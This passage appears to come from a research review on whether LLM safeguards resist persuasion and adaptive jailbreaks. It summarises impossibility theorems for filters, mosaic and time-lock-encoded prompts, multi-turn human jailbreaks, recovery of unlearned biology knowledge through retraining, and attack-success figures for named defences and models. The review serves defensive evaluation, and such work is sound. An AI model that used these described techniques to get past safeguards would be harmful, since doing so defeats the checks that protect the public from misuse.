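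If that is right, blocking arguments as they appear will never be enough, and the developer has to remove the capability or control who can use it. Researchers have tried to prove parts of this case mathematically. None of their theorems is specifically about persuasion, and how much each one shows depends heavily on its assumptions.

### Why a rare behaviour can come back

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved:

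P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

Here P₋ is the ill-behaved source and α is its weight before any prompt. Safety training makes α small. Wolf and colleagues score every sentence from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and assume that P₋ has a negative average score whatever text comes before. They also assume that the two sources differ by at least β, meaning that each sentence P₋ produces is, on average, more probable under P₋ than under P₊ by a factor of at least e^β.

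The central step is Bayes' rule. When the prompt contains text that is typical of P₋, the model gives P₋ more weight in what it writes next. After n such sentences, the odds in favour of P₋ are roughly

α ÷ (1 − α) × e^(βn)

If α is above zero, the exponential eventually outweighs it. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt brings the model's average score to within ε of the worst level that they assume for P₋, and that this prompt needs no more than

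(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences. Because α appears inside a logarithm, making the bad behaviour much rarer lengthens the attack only slightly. If β is 5, cutting α from one in a million to one in a trillion adds fewer than three sentences.

The same method shows how much some of the patches help. A protective prompt forces the attacker to write more, roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. If the developer samples n answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs about (log n)/β extra sentences. In a conversation, the model's own refusals also count as well-behaved text, so the attacker has to outweigh those too. Each of these increases the amount of text the attacker must write, but only by a finite amount.

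Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They couldn't extract an ill-behaved source from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used its writing to prompt the original. The original model began to turn disagreeable after about three sentences, and a standard protective prompt delayed this by about one more sentence. They also estimated that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the version without safety training. They conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

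The theorem assumes that a model can be split into distinct sources, one of which behaves badly whatever comes before. People often summarise it as showing that any behaviour with a non-zero probability can be brought out, which is too broad. A language model gives every possible token some probability, so even one with no knowledge of chemistry has a minute chance of writing a correct recipe for a nerve agent, but no amount of pleading would make that likely. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a model in this way is a modelling choice, and their experiments covered attitudes (agreeableness and opposition to immigration) rather than technical help.

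The prompts that the proof constructs aren't persuasive either. They are the kind of text the ill-behaved source would write, whereas a plea from someone who claims to be a nurse reads like something a responsible person would write. So the theorem is a good reason to doubt that making a behaviour rare makes it unreachable, but it doesn't show that a plea can reach it.

### Whether a filter can judge meaning

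*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines filters, starting with those for programs, because language models can write malware. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether its behaviour falls into a given class, unless the class contains all behaviours or none. So no filter can detect every harmful program without ever blocking a harmless one.

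They accept that this doesn't strictly apply in practice, because real computers have limited memory and models write answers of limited length. A filter can also avoid the problem by blocking any program it can't verify, though this blocks some good programs too. The same theorem applies to antivirus software, which is still useful even though malware authors keep getting past it.

Glukhov and colleagues have a second argument that does cover short texts. A filter that should block a text should also block an encrypted copy that the user can decrypt. They assume that the model can apply any reversible code a user describes, and that the filter has no information about which codes the user knows. For any harmless output, such as a soup recipe, some reversible code turns a forbidden text into exactly that output, and the user might be using that code. The filter would then have to block the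 recipe and, by the same reasoning, every other output, so it can only block everything or allow everything.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the filter doesn't know the code. A user normally has to explain the code to the model, and a filter that reads the whole exchange can read the explanation too. Glukhov and colleagues concede that their strict result doesn't cover filters that consider inputs and outputs together, as the exchange classifiers described earlier do. An attacker is also unlikely to have a code that turns a particular forbidden text into a convincing soup recipe, because designing one would require already knowing the text. In practice, attackers use general-purpose codes, and the results often look odd.

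Their third argument, which is more worrying in practice, is that acceptable parts can be combined into a forbidden whole. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, is made of functions that have ordinary uses, so a user could request them in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. It defeats a filter in the same way as a weapons project divided into innocent-looking tasks.

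Even a model that can reply only "yes" or "no" can in principle reveal a forbidden text one bit at a time. This would be very impractical, since at eight bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 separate conversations.

Mosaic prompts also require the user to know how the parts fit together. An experienced programmer may know this for ransomware, but the novices the weapons classifiers are mainly meant to stop often won't. Glukhov and colleagues give the example that a model that supplies single letters gives the user no information, because the user must already know the text to arrange them.

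*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) defines a measure of how much forbidden information an attacker can expect to gain over a fixed number of interactions, and proposes a defence that randomises answers to keep this amount below a limit. Limiting leaks is a weaker guarantee than preventing them, but a defender could conceivably achieve it. The limit would presumably fail if the attacker could start again under a new account.

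### Filters that are weaker than the model

A filter has to run quickly and use little computing power, or it would add too much to the cost of every answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and her colleagues noticed that the qualities that make filters attractive also limit their security. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), which Goldwasser co-authored, developed this observation into a proof.

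The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. The best-known version uses the function

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large prime numbers and r is a random number. Cryptographers believe that anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square r and its successive results t times in a row, and that using more computers doesn't speed this up. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Locking a message is therefore quick, but opening it takes as long as the sender chooses.

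Ball and colleagues describe an attacker who locks a harmful request in a puzzle that looks like a string of random numbers. A program that writes innocent prompts uses random numbers to choose its words, so the attacker gives it the puzzle instead, and the result reads like any other innocent prompt. A model equipped to recover the numbers from the words can solve the puzzle and obey the request. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without solving it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The argument assumes that such puzzles exist, that the filter runs much faster than the model, and that innocent prompts are varied.

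They prove a similar result for output filters, even ones with more computing power than the model, but only when the harm is hard to recognise. One of their examples is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem gives little reason to doubt a filter that looks for plain instructions for a nerve agent.

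Ball and colleagues' counterexample is a model that searches its prompts for hidden puzzles, which no ordinary model does. They accept that this may seem contrived, but reply that a filter with no access to a model's internals ought to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't. That matters to a regulator who has to supervise models without seeing inside them, but a company that filters its own model only needs the filter to work for that model. Ball and colleagues also point out that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, a thief stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that experts had considered a theoretical edge case.

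Some evidence from real filters supports this case. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the later version of the work, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) sent 1,097 jailbreak prompts to two small filters. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% and ShieldGemma, a Google filter, let through 79%. When they encoded the prompts in five simple ways, the rates were 66–88% for Llama Guard 2 and 78–92% for ShieldGemma. Quanta Magazine reports that another team got coded requests past the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

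The rise for Llama Guard 2 fits the theory well, since the filter didn't do the work needed to decode the request. The theory doesn't explain the starting rates, because those prompts weren't encoded. The filters missed them because they were poor at recognising jailbreaks, and a better filter of the same size might catch more. Encoded text is also conspicuous, so a developer can block any message the filter can't read and affect few honest users. This wouldn't work against persuasive messages, which the filter can read.

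The theorem also doesn't cover defences such as probes. It applies to filters outside the model, whereas a probe reads the model's activations and so benefits from the model's own decoding of a message. Ball and colleagues conclude that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment, which is an argument for building safety into the model rather than giving up on it.

Defences that rewrite the prompt face these difficulties too. Ball and colleagues extend their result to filters that may edit a prompt, as long as the edits keep its meaning. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) reaches a related conclusion without cryptography. Suppose every prompt has a risk score, a rewriting defence leaves safe prompts unchanged, and small changes in a prompt cause only small changes in the rewritten version. If the possible prompts form a connected space, the defence must also leave unchanged at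 least one prompt that lies exactly on the borderline between safe and unsafe. Under further conditions, some clearly unsafe prompts also stay unsafe after rewriting.

Real text comes in separate tokens, so smoothness is an idealisation. *The Defense Trilemma* also has a version for finite sets, in which a defence that makes every prompt safe must lose information. If the defence turns a harmful prompt into a safe one and leaves safe prompts unchanged, two different prompts end up with the same wording. Losing information only from harmful prompts would be fine, but summarisers shorten honest messages too, which is probably why the ones that Zeng and colleagues tested made GPT-4 less helpful.

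### Attacks that exist but are hard to find

A proof that an attack exists doesn't establish how long someone would take to find it. Passwords are useful even though a correct guess always exists, because guessing a strong one can take too long to be practical. A random password of 12 letters and digits has about 3 × 10²¹ possibilities, and an attacker making a billion guesses a second would need around 100,000 years to try them all.

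Wolf and colleagues give a worryingly short length for their prompt, but a short prompt can still be hard to find, as the password example shows. Their proof builds the prompt by sampling from the ill-behaved source, which attackers can't access. The experiment on Llama 2 suggests that an imitation of that source can be good enough, at least when the target behaviour is an attitude and the attacker has a similar model to fine-tune.

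The theorems are also about the worst case, whereas the risk to the public depends on how many people try, how long they persist, how often they succeed and how much harm each success does. A model that fails catastrophically on one prompt that nobody finds is safer in practice than a model that complies with one plea in fifty, though the same theorem might apply to both.

A narrow enough task even allows a guarantee. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) points out that if a trusted filter can run a judge on every output and replace each bad one with a known safe answer, the judge will accept the final output for every possible prompt. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, but for fixed secrets the judge can be very simple. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ways to stop a model from revealing known secret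 values. A filter that compared each answer with a list of the secrets had no leaks in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually failed. Persuasion doesn't work on a check for matching text, but no list could contain every harmful explanation. A filter for harmful advice therefore has to judge meaning, which brings back the problems above.

People who work in security generally accept that they can't make attacks impossible, so they try to make them take more time and effort than they are worth. A safe only has to withstand drilling for longer than a burglar can stay in the building. It took 30 hours of expert work to find one serious weakness in the latest Anthropic classifiers, which is a real achievement by this standard, whatever the theorems imply about undiscovered attacks. Glukhov and colleagues largely agree. They want developers to treat the problem as one of computer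 security, with access controls and monitoring of users, because people in that field have long experience of managing problems they can't solve.

This reply is persuasive for most misuse, but it has limits. Cryptographers have strong reasons to believe that guessing a random password is slow, whereas nobody has shown that finding a persuasive argument must be. The work per user also falls quickly if people share what they find. If a thousand people use a jailbreak that took 30 hours to develop, that is less than two minutes of work each. And if a single success could help someone to cause a pandemic, making jailbreaks take a lot of work may not be enough, because a well-funded group could pay people to do it. The case for removing the capability altogether is strongest for harms of this kind.

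### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer can try to stop a dangerous capability from forming. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models from scratch on data with certain biology texts removed. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, so a developer can't rely on outside filters.

The filter that O'Brien and colleagues built has two stages. The first checks each training document for key terms, which a language model drew from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. Any document with at least two of these terms goes to a small classifier, which decides whether to remove it. More than 90% of documents pass the keyword check and need no further review. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version,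 O'Brien and colleagues omitted the classifier and removed every document the keywords flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase.

They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that tend to go with dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they removed the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also used a harder format, in which the model never compares the options side by side, and on which the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models' scores on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense didn't noticeably fall.

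O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the filtered models on the threat-related documents for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards added after training. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and the researchers admit that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think good data may be the real obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect.

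Supplying the knowledge in the prompt was much easier. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer with the right scientific abstract but not without it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and use them.

This is less of a problem for persuasion when the user has to supply the dangerous document, because that user already has most of what they wanted, and O'Brien and colleagues note that people can use a search engine themselves. It is more of a problem if the model can search the web and combine what it finds over many steps. A user could then persuade the model to collect the missing knowledge, so the developer would again depend on refusals and filters.

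O'Brien and colleagues didn't test persuasion, and their models weren't trained as chatbots, so it is an inference that filtered models would resist persuasion. The inference is strong for precise facts, because a plea contains no information about how to handle a virus. It is weaker for much larger models, which might work out some missing facts from the biology they did learn. The study leaves this open because its models were small and less capable than other open models of their size.

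Filtering also withholds the knowledge from people who need it, such as vaccine researchers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive documents in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. This uses the model's ability to learn from the prompt, but the company then has to verify who its users are.

### Unlearning after training

Retraining a large model from scratch is very expensive, so researchers have also looked for ways to remove knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. The developer usually adjusts the weights to damage performance on one collection of texts while preserving it on another.

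O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with two such methods. One was the circuit breaking described earlier, and the other added latent adversarial training, in which the developer alters the model's activations to bring out the unwanted knowledge and trains the model to withstand this. With ordinary prompts, both methods did about as well as filtering, slightly better on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse in the harder format. Both did better than filtering when the prompt included 16 sample questions with answers.

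When O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no particular focus on biology, the filtered models learned nothing relevant, but the models with circuit breakers quickly recovered their knowledge of virology. A few harmless articles on other subjects couldn't have taught them this, so the facts must still have been in the weights. Current unlearning methods seem to hide knowledge more than remove it. Attackers could also consistently undo earlier methods within a few hundred steps of retraining.

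An attacker who can only send messages to a closed model can't retrain it, so hidden knowledge may be safe enough there. But some untried prompt could still reach that knowledge, which is the situation Wolf and colleagues describe. A filtered model contains less of it for any prompt to reach.

Filtering and circuit breakers work well together. Circuit breakers often stopped a model from using dangerous information even when the abstract was in the prompt, which filtering alone couldn't do. The combination also resisted sample questions and direct tampering with activations better than filtering alone. But every defence in the study, including the combination, failed when O'Brien and colleagues both retrained the model and supplied the documents.

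The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, because they thought wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This didn't clearly work better than filtering, and training on the false documents often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that text that only sounded like biology had made the models better at guessing.

### Harms that need only common skills

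Filtering works best when a harm depends on precise knowledge found in few documents. The details of how to modify a virus appear in few places, and a model can write essays, explain contracts and fix code without them.

The results are much less encouraging for toxic language and for general willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies in which researchers removed toxic or harmful text before training. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. Those researchers suggest that a model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this is true of tendencies, which don't require precise knowledge, but not of specialised facts. This is a hypothesis, though it fits both sets of results.

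Much of what people use persuasion to get from models falls on the unfavourable side of this line. To draft a real letter from a bank, a model must write politely, know roughly how banks write and have some sense of what worries their customers, and the same skills let it write a fraudulent one. Harassment requires even less, since a model that can write a sincere message to a friend can also write a cruel one. A developer could remove these abilities only by taking ordinary letters, arguments and conversations out of the training data, and the resulting model would be of little use to anyone.

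Cybercrime falls in between. A newly discovered flaw in a program is rare knowledge that a developer could try to exclude, but most of the code in a piece of ransomware is ordinary programming. Filtering can therefore reduce the damage from persuasion where a single successful jailbreak would do the most harm, but the model could still be persuaded to help with most everyday fraud and abuse.

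## Do the defences hold when the attacker adapts?

A developer who can't remove a model's ability to write a fraudulent letter has to rely on protective prompts, classifiers and refusal training. Most of the good results for these defences come from static tests, including the 2% attack success rate that Zeng and colleagues measured for their tuned summariser. Researchers disagree about how well such results predict protection in real use, where someone who gets a refusal can try another argument.

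Sceptics think a low attack success rate in a static test means very little, and point to defences that passed such a test and then failed almost completely when attackers adapted. Supporters of current safeguards reply that many of those failures took skilled attackers with plenty of time or computing power, and that slowing attackers down is worthwhile in itself. Part of the disagreement is that sceptics want to measure whether an attacker eventually succeeds, while supporters want to measure how long it takes.

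### Twelve defences that had passed their own tests

The sceptics' strongest evidence comes from Nasr and colleagues, who in October 2025 released attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. An adaptive attacker succeeded more than 90% of the time against 10 of the 12. The work appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Some of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the criticism comes partly from inside the industry.

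Only two of the twelve defences were meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten guard against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in something the model reads for its user, such as an email or a web page. The user is then the victim rather than the attacker.

| Defence | How it works | Threat | Success of automated attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Protective prompt found by automated search | Jailbreaks | 96–98% |
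| Circuit breakers | Training that disrupts harmful internal states | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Hidden instructions | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's task after the outside text | Hidden instructions | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training on examples of attacks | Hidden instructions | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on examples of attacks | Hidden instructions | 96% |
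| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | Hidden instructions | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | Hidden instructions | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret test task | Hidden instructions | Above 80%, on a different measure |
| MELON | Second run that checks the first | Hidden instructions | 76–95% |

Nasr and colleagues warn that the figures are not comparable across defences. They tested each defence in much the same setting as its developers had, so the tasks and the definition of success vary. PIGuard's 71% is therefore not evidence that it is a better defence than circuit breakers.

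RPO is the best test so far of how much a protective prompt can do. Its developers had a program search for wording that held up against known attacks. Two automated attackers still got harmful answers to 98% and 96% of HarmBench requests. Nasr and colleagues also saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked on the same models with and without protective prompts.

The attackers had advantages that most users lack. The attacker that beat both jailbreak defences was a language model with no safety training. It had a description of the defence, and its attempts were scored using the probabilities that the target assigned to a harmful answer, which users of an ordinary chat service can't see. It also had 32 sessions of five attempts for each request. If one success in 160 attempts is enough, independent attempts with a 2% chance each would succeed on about 96% of requests.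 The actual attempts weren't independent, though, because the attacker learned from them.

Knowing how the defence worked helped the attacker, though perhaps less than one might expect. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless task and compares its actions across the two runs. An attacker with no knowledge of this defence succeeded 76% of the time, and one with full knowledge succeeded 95% of the time. Much of the attacker's success therefore came from persistent searching, which a static test leaves out.

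Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition for human attackers, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat all 40 challenges, which covered ten models and five defences. On a subset of the challenges, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A challenge counted as beaten if anyone succeeded, so the result is weak evidence of what one person could do in an evening. The competition also tested only hidden instructions.

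### How much of this applies to persuasion

The attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study often arrived at persuasion, though the study wasn't about it. Several of the successful messages it prints are fluent English that relies on a false purpose or an appeal to an invented policy, and one of these beat RPO. An attacker that can try anything and keeps whatever works seems to end up with the sort of text that perplexity filters can't catch.

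The results for hidden instructions are harder to apply to persuasion. In one respect prompt injection should be the easier problem, because a simple rule would solve it: a model should never take orders from an email it was asked to summarise. No such rule exists for a user, who is entitled to ask for things and give reasons. If defences fail even with a clear rule to enforce, that is discouraging for defences against persuasion. But filters that read the model's answer can often detect a jailbreak more easily than an injection, because step-by-step instructions for a nerve agent look dangerous in almost any context, while a hidden instruction can look as innocent as a request to delete a file.

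The detectors in the table were also fairly basic. Except for Google's Model Armor, whose design is secret, they were small language classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that stacking more detectors doesn't solve the problem, though they accept that detectors stop some unsophisticated attackers. They didn't test a summariser, a paraphraser or anything like Anthropic's exchange classifier.

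They are slightly more hopeful about adversarial training, if the attacker keeps adapting to the model during training. Training on a fixed collection of attacks failed in their experiments, as it had years earlier for image classifiers. Attacks that adapt during training did make image classifiers meaningfully more robust, but only against the kinds of attack used in training. Doing the same for persuasion would require an attacker model that invents new arguments rather than new wordings of old ones.

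### Attackers who can keep talking

Zeng and colleagues tested only single messages. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) let experienced human testers carry on a conversation with the model. The models they tested are now out of date, since every open defence in the study protected a small version of Llama 3.

The testers tried to break four defences, including circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Up to three testers could try the same request independently, each for at most 30 minutes. An answer counted as harmful only if both the human reviewers and GPT-4o judged it harmful.

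The human testers succeeded on 70.4% of requests against CYGNET, a closed model whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for every attack they tried. On the three open defences, Li and colleagues compared the testers with six automated attacks, counting a request as broken if any of the six worked. The testers still did better, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. A successful conversation took between 13 and 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

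About 92% of the successes took more than one turn (a message and its reply). This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the extra turns helped, because nobody had asked the testers to try with one message and many may have used several simply because they could. The experiment replaced both programs with people and single messages with conversations, so it can't show which change mattered more. Li and colleagues suggest a follow-up that restricts people to a single turn. The testers could also use methods other than persuasion, such as disguising the text. The study ran the models without any filters around them.

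Li and colleagues also found that testers could use conversation to recover knowledge that unlearning had only hidden. They used 43 questions to test a model whose developers had tried to remove its knowledge of dangerous biology. The testers' success rate was about 26 percentage points higher than that of all the automated attacks combined. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and found this task harder than the HarmBench requests, even with a combined 240 hours.

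*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in automated tests. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 resisted nearly all fixed disguises, and most of the remaining failures came from attackers that adapted over repeated attempts.

### What Cisco measured

In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that researchers at Cisco, which sells AI security products, had got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, gradually steering the conversations to obtain information about biological weapons. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reported this alongside success rates of 8% to 88% across 15 models, so a reader could easily mistake 88% for the rate on bioweapon questions.

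*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco report, had published that range in May for attacks on many subjects. The 88% figure is for a version of Grok, which wasn't one of the three chatbots in the bioweapon test. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* describes the same investigation but doesn't give the range. Neither article reports how many conversations failed, so the five-turn result is evidence that such a bypass is possible, but not of how often it works.

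Conley and Chang's report is more useful for its comparison of single messages with conversations. They sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 models and ran a total of 6,986 attacks within longer conversations across all 15. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against some of the models.

| Model | Single prompts | Attacks in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
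| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 performed almost identically on single prompts, but in conversation GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5.

The fall from 34% to 8% for Nova 2 Lite is odd. An attacker with several turns can do everything that an attacker with one turn can, so the same attacker making the same requests shouldn't do worse. This fall and similar ones for Amazon's other two models suggest that the two tests differed in more than the number of turns. The increases for the remaining models may therefore not be due entirely to the extra turns either.

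These rates also understate what a patient attacker could do, because Conley and Chang count the share of attacks that succeed rather than the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeds. But they pushed the rates up by deliberately including prompts that tend to succeed and by testing the models without the filters that surround a finished product.

Conley and Chang also grouped the conversations by approach, and found that an attack's success depended far more on the model than on the approach. Averaged over all models, role-play had the highest success rate, at 30%, and gradual escalation the lowest, at 20%. Within any one approach, the success rates against the weakest and strongest models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

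### How long experts now need

There is good evidence that current safeguards have become harder to break, at least in some areas. Much of it comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose experts try to break the safeguards and record how long it takes. They look for universal jailbreaks, and count one as strong if the answers it produces are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

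AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on the later one. AISI attributes the increase to extra layers of defence, including safety training such as deliberative alignment, classifiers like Anthropic's, and quicker fixes for newly found weaknesses.

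The 40-fold increase comes from one pair of systems, and part of it reflects a failure to fix a publicly known weakness. In the ten-minute case, the expert only had to find and exploit that weakness, while the seven-hour case required a new jailbreak. A company can gain a lot of time by fixing known weaknesses, which is worth doing but doesn't make the model any better at resisting a new argument.

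AISI also found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, including the one that took seven hours to jailbreak. Safeguards improved much more slowly outside biology. Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. So safeguards are probably also weakest in areas where filtering the training data can't help, such as fraud and harassment.

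In more recent cybersecurity testing, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, and that some took only hours to develop. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

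GPT-5.6 Sol did much better in a different test. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a program that broke known jailbreaks into parts and recombined them into several hundred thousand prompts. The program found none that worked universally on GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Finding universal jailbreaks for every subject in the test cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

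The two results for GPT-5.6 differ widely, since a few hours of an expert's time costs far less than $14,000. OpenAI's repairs before launch may account for part of the difference, but the more likely reason is that FAR.AI's program recombined existing methods, while AISI's experts could invent new ones. FAR.AI says that its figures assume a low-effort attacker, and that for some models expert knowledge multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. Its ranking is good evidence that Grok 4.5 is easier to break than Fable 5, but much weaker evidence that either would withstand an attacker who invents a new method.

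The time and cost of breaking a defence can also fall without any change to the defence. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a program can do the work, the hours an expert used to need are no longer a useful measure. Some attackers also keep their methods private so that companies can't fix the weakness, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*. A collection of public jailbreaks will therefore always miss some of the methods in use.

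None of this contradicts Nasr and colleagues, who say they weren't studying how hard each defence is to break. They would not call a defence secure if a few days of computing could defeat it. AISI thinks strong safeguards on the most capable systems can still delay the point at which a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. Both positions seem right, but only the one held by Nasr and colleagues is relevant to whether a safeguard is a fundamental fix, while a company deciding whether to deploy one is helped only by AISI's.

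### What a convincing test would contain

A static test remains useful for finding defences that don't work and for checking that a new version of a model still resists old attacks. An adaptive automated attacker is a harder test that can also be repeated. Its success shows that the defence is broken, but a person may succeed where it fails, as happened in the competition. Expert testing gives the best estimate of the effort needed to break a defence, but it is slow and its results depend on who the experts are.

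To test whether the tuned summariser of Zeng and colleagues protects against persuasion, researchers should give attackers a full description of it and let them query it freely. The attackers should include people skilled at persuasion as well as people skilled at jailbreaks, and they should be able to talk for as long as they like and change their argument after a refusal. The summariser's training should leave out whole persuasion techniques so that the attackers can use them in the test.

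The test would also need some attackers to face the model without the summariser, and some to send plain requests the same number of times. As a hypothetical example, persuasion might get answers to 40 of 50 requests without the summariser and 10 with it, while plain repetition gets 10 either way. The summariser would then have removed everything that persuasion added, and the remaining 10 answers would be a failure of the model's refusal training. Without the plain requests for comparison, the summariser would seem to have failed on a fifth of requests.

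Researchers should plot the share of requests that have received a harmful answer after ten minutes, an hour, a day and so on, because a single rate doesn't show how much effort the attacks took. People should also read the answers counted as successes. Nasr and colleagues checked theirs by hand after finding that automated attackers sometimes earned high scores without achieving the real goal.

Even a perfect result has limits. If attackers find a way through at a steady rate of λ per hour, the chance that they find none in H hours is

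exp(−λH)

If attackers spend 300 hours without a success, the success rate λ could still be as high as one per hundred hours, because at that rate the chance of seeing no success is exp(−3), or about 5%. Assuming a steady rate is also generous to the defence, because attackers learn as they go and may find nothing for weeks before one idea defeats it entirely.

The same test should include honest users, with the defence at the same settings. A nurse with a real reason for her question should go through the same summariser as someone pretending to be a nurse, and testers should record whether she gets a useful answer. Anthropic's classifier programmes come closest to this standard. They included informed attackers, a count of the hours they spent and a refusal rate on real traffic, but they covered only weapons and didn't separate persuasion from other kinds of attack.

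## Are more capable models easier or harder to persuade?

If each new generation of models resists persuasion better than the last, ordinary progress might prevent many of the jailbreaks that the defences above can't. But progress might also make models easier to persuade, because persuasive messages rely on meaning and social cues, which more capable models understand better. Researchers have reported both trends. Many of the models they compare differ in safety training as well as capability, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the results.

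### The claim that stronger models are more vulnerable

Zeng and colleagues concluded that stronger models may be more vulnerable to persuasion if they belong to a susceptible family. Within three trials, their attack succeeded on 88% of requests to GPT-4 and 86% of requests to GPT-3.5. They suggest that a more capable and helpful model understands persuasion better and therefore responds to it more.

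That lead is one request out of 50. After ten trials GPT-3.5 was ahead, also by one request. GPT-4's greater capability evidently didn't protect it, but there is little sign that it made GPT-4 more vulnerable. As noted earlier, the evidence that defences work less well on more advanced models is also weak.

The Claude models resisted every persuasive prompt, so something other than capability must matter a great deal. Zeng and colleagues suggest the cause may be Anthropic's use of AI feedback to teach Claude which answers to prefer. Filters are another possible cause. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) point out in *HarmBench* that Anthropic's developer interface included filters that testers couldn't switch off, so outsiders couldn't measure how much of the resistance came from the model itself.

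### The same attack with far lower success rates

Mazeika and colleagues also tested persuasion on the same versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table compares the two studies, using the 200 HarmBench requests that most resemble AdvBench.

| Model | Zeng and colleagues: requests with a success in 3 trials | HarmBench: persuasive prompts that succeeded | HarmBench: plain requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
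| Llama 2 7B | 68% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 10.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 10.8% | 10.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

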